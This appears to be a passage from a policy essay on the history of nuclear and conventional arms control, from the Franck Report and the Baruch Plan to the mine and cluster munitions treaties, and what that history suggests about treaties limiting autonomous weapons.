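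The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to renounce it if others would. If international control looked hopeless, it argued, the United States should put off even a demonstration, so that rivals would have to work "on the basis of guesswork" for as long as possible. Even a reader who expected no treaty therefore had a reason to oppose a surprise attack. The Franck committee did not know that Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had already removed much of the guesswork.

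Five days later a panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Compton and Lawrence, gave the opposite advice in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for the panel. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They sided with colleagues who thought that using the bomb would save American lives and improve the prospects for peace. They also wanted Washington to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it and ask how they might cooperate. They wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" on the political questions.

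The Interim Committee, which advised War Secretary Henry Stimson, accepted the military advice on 21 June. According to the Department of Energy, it decided only that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet Union at the Potsdam conference. He did so on 24 July without saying it was atomic.

Arthur Compton, who sat on the panel, had also attached a critical note to the Franck Report. The Nuclear Museum quotes his objection that without the bomb's use "the world would have no adequate warning" of what another war would bring. Nobody can test that claim, or the Franck committee's claim that a surprise attack would ruin the chances of an agreement. But Oppenheimer himself opposed early restraint in June 1945, which is relevant to anyone who uses his name to argue for it.

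### 1946: how international control would have worked

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its nuclear physicist. Their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors could not work. Making fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors would have to establish what the owners of each plant intended to do with its product. One type of uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and the job would offer "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

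The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run every uranium mine and refinery and every plant that could make bomb material. The Authority would lease fuel to countries for research and power, in a form they could not easily turn into a bomb. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would itself be a violation, so nobody would have to work out what it was for.

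The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own soil would know its rivals could do the same. The United States could keep making bombs at first and would stop at a date it had not yet decided. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United States would have to release during the talks might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

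The plan depended on the technical assumptions that a bomb programme needs uranium, which was correct, and that "denatured" fuel would be useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the second assumption was false.

### What Baruch and Gromyko proposed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch kept the Authority but changed the accompanying terms. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different kind of treaty.

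| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The Authority runs them | The Authority oversees them, with room for private firms | Governments keep them |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns them | The Authority manages them | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | The United States destroys them within three months |
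| Violations | Early warning gives other states time to act | Certain punishment, with no veto | National courts punish them, and the veto stays |

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Baruch wanted speed because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto such punishment, so he asked them to give up the veto in atomic matters. Zaidi and Dafoe think this demand had little strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power was war.

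The order of the steps mattered much more. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have shown Washington how much the Soviet Union had while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's proposed sequence was just as one-sided. According to the Department of Energy, he would have considered compliance measures only after the ban was in force.

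The Soviet position moved somewhat in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files showing that his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international inspection bodies in November, and Stalin approved. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin probably made the concession for appearances, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, and they went no further.

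### Whether 1946 was a missed chance

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last for years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his rule. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. They admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

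This episode suggests that a little more goodwill in 1946 would not have prevented the nuclear arms race, but also that governments sometimes take radical limits seriously. The only country with atomic bombs made it official policy to hand its most secret plants to an international body, even if many of the officials involved doubted that it would ever have to.

The dispute over who should disarm first came from the American nuclear monopoly, and nobody has a monopoly on autonomous weapons. States could therefore accept the same rule on the same day, without any of them having to disarm first. Intrusive inspections, however, are at least as hard a problem now as they were then.

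### 1949: the case against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to build a "super" bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger hydrogen explosion. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, whom Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and destroy 20 to 100 times the area. (The radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area.) All eight members present advised against the effort. They divided over how firmly the United States should commit itself:

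- **Six members, including Oppenheimer**, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", and thought that America's atomic bombs could deter a Soviet one.
- **Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi** wanted Washington to invite other countries to make the same pledge. Nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from abroad, so the pledge would not need inspectors.

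The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for faster work on battlefield atomic weapons.

Fermi and Rabi's proposal is the most useful part of this history for people designing limits today. Under it, outsiders could see a violation, and a state that was cheated would still have enough other weapons to survive. In the trust game, if those weapons raise a state's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the state needs to be only 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back, down from 67 percent.

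The commissioners were divided and sent the question to Truman, who on 31 January 1950 ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Oppenheimer had another chance to argue for delay in 1952, on a panel with the science administrator Vannevar Bush and the CIA's Allen Dulles. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) records the panel's meetings. Bush and other members favoured postponing the first test in case the United States and the Soviet Union could agree not to hold any. The United States held the test that November, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

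The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, later judged the 1949 advice basically correct, reasoning that America's atomic bombs would have kept it safe even if the Soviet Union had built the hydrogen bomb first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The two views are compatible. Restraint would probably have done little harm to American security, and it would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme.

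Oppenheimer's advice was later used against him. At his security hearing in 1954, a lawyer asked whether he had opposed only a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. "No. It opposed the program," he said of the statement he had signed (Time, *The Oppenheimer Case*). The Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance that June. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which he had directed, attributes the decision to his politics and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and says it had nothing to do with mishandling secrets. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the ruling in 2022 and said the Commission had broken its own rules (*Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, 2022).

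### The limits that came later

Governments eventually agreed on a series of nuclear limits, each under particular conditions.

| Agreement | What it limited | What helped to make it possible | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Fear of fallout, the Cuban crisis, tests that were visible from abroad | Underground tests |
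| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | A shared superpower interest, scarce material | The five existing arsenals |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Rough parity, satellites | The number of warheads on each missile |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads and their launchers | Decades of practice with inspections | Short-range and stored warheads |

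**The test ban.** An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and radioactive strontium later turned up in milk and children's teeth. The fallout gave the public a reason to want a test ban, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave leaders a reason too. Washington and Moscow first tried to ban all tests, but earthquakes can look like underground explosions. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to tell them apart, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a treaty banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The ban did far more to protect public health than to slow the arms race, since the United States went on to carry out more tests underground than it had held in all the years before the treaty.

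**The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty offered other states civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks if they gave up the bomb and let inspectors account for their nuclear material. American alliances also helped by giving countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and scholars still argue about how much of the result to credit to the treaty. The two superpowers could agree on it fairly easily because it mostly restricted other countries.

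**Launchers and missile defences.** By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and satellites could count the silos. This is close to the parity that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have helped in 1946. In the SALT agreements, the two sides froze their numbers of launchers and limited missile defences to two sites each, since a country that could shoot down missiles would prompt its rival to build more. But they did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both sides put several on each. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, presents the agreements in *Cold War to Code War* as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate, but these rivals did so after each already had enough missiles to destroy the other.

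Under New START the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads, and inspectors could visit bases to count the warheads on a chosen missile. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called for a better one to replace it. No successor appears to be in force.

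Satellites can still count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, and the United States or Russia could add stored warheads to missiles it already has. Past arms control agreements let inspectors check the warheads by looking under the nose cone. A drone's software is also invisible from outside, but no one has yet found a way to inspect it that armies would accept.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. Much of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and some of it came from cuts that the United States and the Soviet Union each announced in 1991 without a treaty. Arms control treaties made the cuts easier to trust and harder to reverse, but they did not cause the change in relations that made the cuts possible.

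### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral norm explains part of this record. Her best evidence comes from wars in which the United States faced an enemy without nuclear weapons, including Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Fear of retaliation should have been weak in those cases, which suggests that something else also kept the United States from using its own. She also shows that officials treated the norm as an obstacle. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, but they failed.

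The rival explanation is deterrence and ordinary military calculation. North Korea and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union did, and American leaders worried about drawing it in. Commanders also found few targets in jungle or mountains that justified an atomic weapon. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul takes a middle position. He thinks leaders held back largely to protect their country's reputation and avoid setting a precedent, a weaker restraint than a taboo because a desperate government could set it aside.

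Deterrence explains well why the two superpowers did not attack each other, but it explains much less about why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Gulf War. The Soviet Union was cooperating with Washington, and Iraq had no nuclear protector. Tannenwald's case for a nuclear taboo is strongest there, though American conventional forces were winning easily and had little need for nuclear weapons.

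The norm against using nuclear weapons gives only limited support to the case for early rules on autonomous weapons. It grew after Hiroshima and partly because of it, as Compton's note had anticipated, and governments have kept building the weapons. The norm also has a clear boundary, because everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded. Thomas Schelling thought the limit held because of this clarity, since two enemies can both recognise "none" without negotiating. A norm that a person must select each target has no such boundary when observers cannot tell whether a person or a machine made the selection.

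### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s money | A kit that lets a drone home in by itself costs about $1,500 |
| Choke point | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None for simple systems, since civilian chips are enough |
| Visibility | Outsiders can detect tests and large plants | A software setting may be the only difference |
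| Makers | Nine states | Many states and private companies |
| Civilian use | Power and medicine, at a limited number of sites | Cars, phones, farms and warehouses |
| Destructiveness | One bomb can destroy a city | One drone usually destroys one target |

The most important difference between nuclear and autonomous weapons is that nuclear weapons depend on uranium, a material whose supply can be controlled. Barnard and colleagues wrote in 1946 that controlling atomic energy would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get it from "clay or iron". The parts of an autonomous drone are common, as clay and iron are, and an international body could not realistically own all the world's cameras and small processors. Controls on the most advanced chips are more realistic but would not cover most drones.

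Zaidi and Dafoe list several further differences between nuclear technology and AI in general. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear research. The public had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the risks of accidents with AI are harder to picture. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. This difference would make parity, which SALT depended on, harder to define.

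Civilian use of the technology behind autonomous weapons also leaves a treaty with less to offer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised reactors and know-how that most countries could not easily get elsewhere. A country that stays out of a treaty on autonomous weapons can still buy cameras, processors and navigation software commercially.

Autonomous weapons are less destructive than nuclear weapons, which partly helps supporters of a treaty. Nuclear inspectors had to catch small violations because a dozen hidden bombs could decide a war. Inspectors of autonomous weapons could let small violations pass if they could find large ones, since a dozen hidden drones would make little difference. This advantage shrinks if one software update can make a whole fleet autonomous. Lower destructiveness also makes leaders less afraid, and fear helped to bring about the test ban.

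In *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas draws three lessons from nuclear history that hold despite most of these differences. The first is that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even among states able to build it. The second is that communities of experts can influence governments, as when American and Soviet scientists helped persuade theirs that missile defences would feed the arms race. The third is that complicated systems whose parts react quickly to each other sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, as nuclear false alarms show. Maas doubts that a promise of "meaningful human control" will prevent such accidents in military AI.

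His doubt matters to both sides, because governments that oppose a treaty rely on human judgment as their safeguard, and many supporters want to write human control into law. If the person supervising a weapon cannot follow what it is doing, neither policy will work as intended. Expert communities may also be harder to build than they were in the Cold War. Many of the people who know most about military AI work for companies that compete for defence contracts, and Oppenheimer's treatment in 1954 shows what an official adviser can lose by recommending restraint.

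### Which lessons carry over

Hostile governments can limit weapons they value, and on this important point nuclear history supports the case for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 and 1972 agreements while threatening each other with destruction and without first trusting each other. Both already had nuclear weapons by then. This weakens the claim that time is about to run out for a treaty, but it strengthens the case for continuing to negotiate after armies have started using autonomous weapons.

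Sceptics are right that the early attempts failed, and that later limits usually covered things each side could monitor or no longer badly wanted. Their case is weaker if they conclude that nothing can be done without full inspection. In 1963, negotiators gave up on inspecting underground tests and still agreed on a treaty that most countries have kept.

The method of 1946 would be the hardest to apply to military autonomy, because it depended on owning a scarce material. Fermi and Rabi's method of 1949 has better prospects because it starts with the violations outsiders can see. Outsiders usually cannot see who selected a target, but they can see what a manufacturer advertises and exports, and they may be able to detect large groups of drones operating close to a rival's nuclear forces. States could agree not to sell weapons designed to hunt people without a human decision, and to keep uncrewed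 systems away from each other's missile submarines. Like the test ban, such rules would be partial, leaving much military autonomy unrestricted.

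## What happened to earlier limits on other weapons

Most other weapons that governments have tried to limit since 1899 were much easier to build than nuclear weapons, and in that respect they are closer to autonomous drones. Governments limited some of these weapons before anyone had used them and others after decades of use. One limit held through a world war, while another lasted a few weeks.

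### Poison gas

At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had yet used such a shell in battle, so the agreement was an early restraint norm in the strict sense. It failed in World War I, the first war in which it was tested, when armies on both sides fired gas shells.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, describe how the prewar ban on poison gas projectiles collapsed during the First World War. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914. Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915, without effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France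 protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine from canisters a few months later, and the warring armies eventually fired 66 million gas shells.

In 1915, nobody knew how useful gas would be, and generals were desperate to break the stalemate. Germany also feared that France would have gas weapons first, partly because American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a gas shell. Exaggerated claims about a rival's autonomous drones could create the same fear today.

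By 1918 armies had gas masks and understood better what gas could do. Gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states keep them. It had no inspectors, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. During the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and used almost none of it in battle. Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against forces that had no gas of their own.

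The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added a ban on possession and a system of inspections, and its members have since destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Some governments have still used gas. Price (2013) argues in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that a norm can survive violations, depending on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. Governments largely ignored Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s. After a gas attack killed about 1,400 people in Syria in 2013, international pressure led Syria to join the convention, although 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not moved any country to act.

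Both sides in Syria denied using gas, as Iraq had before them, according to BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*. These denials suggest that they knew others would condemn the act. But Syria used chemical weapons again after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the taboo affected its public statements more than its conduct.

### Bombing from the air

The 1899 conference also banned dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates were unsure what such craft would be able to do. States renewed the ban in 1907, four years after the first aeroplane flight, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign. All three did accept a rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means". In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians.

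In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted fuller rules. Aircraft could bomb only military targets, and could not attack even those if it meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, they could attack anyway if the target was important enough. No government adopted these rules, and they would have been hard to follow, since ports, factories and railway stations are mostly in or near cities.

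Restraint lasted for a while even without a treaty. When President Roosevelt appealed to European governments in September 1939 not to bomb civilians, Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Germany was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and Hitler reserved decisions on "terror attacks" for himself. On 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and within weeks each side was attacking the other's cities.

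Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and anger. The accident was not the only cause. Britain had been bombing industrial targets in German cities since May, so inaccurately that it was hitting the cities themselves. Still, the episode shows a weakness in any rule that depends on what an attacker meant to hit. Londoners could see where the bombs had landed but not that the crews were lost. A government whose civilians die in a strike by a malfunctioning drone would have the same trouble telling whether the strike was deliberate.

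### Submarine attacks on merchant ships

Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, when most delegates expected them to do little more than guard coasts. The conference voted the ban down, although a Belgian delegate later recalled that most powers had seemed ready to accept it if everyone did.

Governments instead applied the existing law of the sea, under which a warship had to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its concealment, which is its main protection, and it has no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In 1915 Germany accepted a United States proposal that both sides limit submarine attacks, but Britain refused it. Germany abandoned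 all restraint in January 1917.

The main naval powers wrote the same rule into the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, which Germany joined. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to obey it. That evening a German captain, apparently mistaking the liner *Athenia* for an armed ship, sank it without warning and killed more than 100 people. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship, including those that used their radios when stopped. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg the judges did not base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, because Britain and the United States had fought the same way.

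The submarine rules failed because a captain who obeyed them put his own crew in danger, even though the rules were clear and sinkings were hard to hide. A rule that every drone must wait for an operator's approval would have a similar defect wherever jamming is heavy, because an army that obeyed it would lose many of its drones.

### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. These weapons act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

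The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme continued into the 1990s.

This precedent best supports governments that fear secret cheating. The Soviet Union broke its promise for about two decades, and the United States, which kept its own, could not prove it. Scharre and Lamberth still rate the convention as generally successful because most members have complied. The deception also did the United States little harm because it had other weapons to fall back on, as it would have had under Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal. A state that gave up autonomous drones could likewise fall back on remotely piloted ones.

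### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the CCW parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. No army had used one in war, but China displayed a portable model at an arms fair that year, and the US Army was close to producing another before the Pentagon cancelled it that autumn. No state is confirmed to have used such a weapon since.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents this protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies field them. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, disagrees. Drawing on her own historical study and one by Sean Watts, she lists twelve conditions that favour a ban:

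- The weapon is ineffective, or other means can achieve much the same result.
- It is familiar, states have regulated something like it before, it would not upset the military or social order, and armies do not yet depend on it.
- It causes needless injury, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or is notorious enough to mobilise the public.
- States are committed to a rule, its scope is narrow and clear, and others can identify violations.

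Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. The ban on them still let armies use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and aim weapons with lasers, even if this accidentally blinded someone. Governments also knew exactly what they were giving up. For autonomous weapons, Crootof found that only one condition, the engagement of campaigners, clearly favoured a ban. Most of the others were inconclusive, irrelevant or unfavourable.

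Much of what has happened since supports Crootof's argument. Armies use more autonomy than they did in 2015, and violations are no easier to detect. The definition agreed in September 2026 improves one condition, clarity of scope. Crootof did favor regulating the weapons, however, and proposed a framework convention with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

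Anti-personnel mines do not meet several of Crootof's conditions. Armies had used them for more than a century, stockpiled tens of millions of them and written them into their defence plans. States first tried to regulate mines through a 1980 CCW protocol, which limited where armies could lay them and required armies to mark certain minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

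When the CCW parties could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty, and 122 signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gives results recorded by campaigners, whose annual report is the standard source: members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, although the United States pledged in 2014 to stop using the mines outside the Korean peninsula.

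Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and some fail to explode until a civilian touches them. In the Kosovo war of 1999, American and British aircraft dropped about 380,000 bomblets. At the specified failure rate of 5 percent, 19,000 of them would have remained live on the ground. Ninety-four states signed a ban in 2008. By 2022 no signatory had used the weapons, but the non-signatories Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia had.

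In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the danger from Russia.

Ukraine has announced that it is suspending the mine treaty until the war ends, which Landmine Monitor (2025) calls unlawful. The treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is fighting, probably because the drafters expected armies to want mines most then. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), researchers have found that Ukraine, Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran are using the mines.

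The mine treaty still has 162 parties because Lebanon and two Pacific states joined while five other states were leaving. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use and production to 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. Half of these were in Myanmar and Syria, which do not belong to the treaty, and many of the Syrian victims were people returning to land where fighting had ended. The total is therefore weak evidence about whether members comply with the treaty.

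The cluster munitions treaty is under strain too. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries and reports rising civilian casualties. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) describes the threat of new purchases and wider spread of these weapons.

### The cases side by side

| Weapon and rule | Timing | Military value | Clarity of the line | How others could check | Under pressure |
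|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1899 | Before use | Unknown | Left out canisters | Attacks visible | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Gas, 1925 | After mass use | Low against masked troops | Clear | Attacks visible | Mostly held in 1939–45 |
| Bombing, 1899–1923 | Before and after first use | Rising | Blurred | Attacks visible, intent hidden | Collapsed in 1940 |
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936 | After mass use | High | Clear but unworkable | Sinkings visible | Collapsed within weeks |
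| Biological, 1972 | After production | Doubtful | Clear | No inspections | Secret Soviet programme |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Before use | Modest | Clear and narrow | No inspections | No confirmed use |
| Mines, 1997 | After mass use | High on a threatened border | Clear | Stockpile reports | Five members left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | After mass use | High against spread-out targets | Clear, with exceptions | Stockpile reports | One member left |

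Limits adopted early have not been consistently more successful than later ones. Of the three rules adopted before the weapon was used in war, only the one on lasers has held. The 1925 gas rule was much more successful than its predecessor, and it came after armies had learned that gas was not decisive.

Timing can also matter because a government gives up less when it has not yet bought the weapon or trained anyone to use it. But at that stage it has to guess what the weapon will become, and governments guessed poorly in 1899. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules work better when they address what a weapon is meant to do, as the laser protocol does, because technical details soon go out of date. The September 2026 definition relies on capability instead. This prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the rule by denying its intentions, but it ties the rule more closely to technology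 that is still changing.

### Why some limits held

Scharre and Lamberth explain the fate of earlier limits by how desirable and how feasible they were. A limit is desirable if states want to take the weapon from their enemies more than they want to keep it. It is feasible if the line is clear, armies can obey it, others can see whether they do, and few states need to agree. Military value matters most. A treaty's legal status seems to have "little to no bearing" on the result, since governments have broken binding treaties and kept informal agreements.

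They use this to explain why Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not gas them. In their view, "no gas" was a clear limit, like the one Schelling saw on nuclear weapons, whereas "some bombing, but not of civilians" left room for constant dispute. Commanders could also keep gas in a depot under central control, while bomber crews were already over enemy territory every night. Each side expected the other to retaliate with gas if attacked with it. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly thought the Allies had them too.

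Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, explains the same war differently. He rates rules by how specific they are, how long they have lasted and how widely states accept them, and finds that these qualities do not adequately explain which limits held. He argues that each military organisation's culture, its settled beliefs about how to fight, often mattered more. Britain's air force believed in winning wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, and it pressed against the limits on bombing sooner than the German air force, which was organised mainly to support armies on the ground. Germany's submarine service existed largely to sink merchant ships, while no major army had built its plans around gas.

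The submarine case favours Legro. By 1939 dozens of states had accepted the 1936 submarine protocol, while neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the gas protocol, so if wide formal acceptance decided which limits lasted, the submarine rule should have outlasted the gas rule. Italy and Japan's use of gas against enemies who could not respond with it favours Scharre and Lamberth. The two explanations can both be right, because a military's habits determine which limits it pushes against and fear of retaliation determines whether it stops.

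Legro's argument implies that officers will resist a rule against autonomous warfare once they have built careers in an organisation dedicated to it, because the rule will threaten their doctrine and budgets. Ukraine and Russia have created separate drone forces, and the United States is setting up its Autonomous Warfare Command. Their officers' future resistance is a better argument for acting early than the claim that early bans usually work.

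Neither explanation accounts for the special horror of poison, which is much older than modern treaties. *Poison Weapons Taboo* reports that one scholar suspects an inherited aversion to toxic substances, Price credits authorities that wanted to exclude a weapon they could not defend against, and another scholar calls the origins "deep and ultimately mysterious". Campaigners against autonomous weapons cannot count on reproducing this horror, because there is no agreed explanation of how it arose.

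### Whether the rules changed arsenals

Sceptics say that treaties mostly ban weapons that armies have already decided to do without. The American decision to give up biological weapons fits that view, since it came three years before the convention. The gas protocol partly fits it too, because generals had already found gas disappointing.

However, it is hard to be sure that a banned weapon was useless, because armies stop improving weapons they do not expect to use. Price thinks chemical weapons fell short of early fears of catastrophe partly because of the taboo against using them. Scharre and Lamberth note that gas would still have some value against a modern army, since soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot less well. They argue that many more states would use gas if usefulness were the only consideration.

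The clearest evidence that rules change arsenals comes from states that gave up weapons they wanted. Finland stayed out of the mine treaty for more than a decade because it relied on mines to defend its long border with Russia. It joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, and Poland destroyed about as many. The treaty did not change how either country saw Russia, and when they decided in 2025 that they needed mines again, they had to start rebuilding their stockpiles.

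The Mine Ban Treaty also influenced some states that had not joined, but the effect was less lasting. The United States narrowed its policy on anti-personnel mines in 2014 without joining, then decided in 2024 to send them to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) records that campaigners in Cambodia protested against the decision that November.

The cluster munitions treaty changed weapon design by making the ability to find a target one of the conditions for keeping a weapon, because bomblets that look for tanks leave fewer duds in fields than bomblets that fall everywhere. Its definition exempts a munition with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure the final wording exempted an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank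 submunitions. These descend over an area, search it with their own sensors and fire at a vehicle they detect. They would probably count as autonomous weapons under the September 2026 definition.

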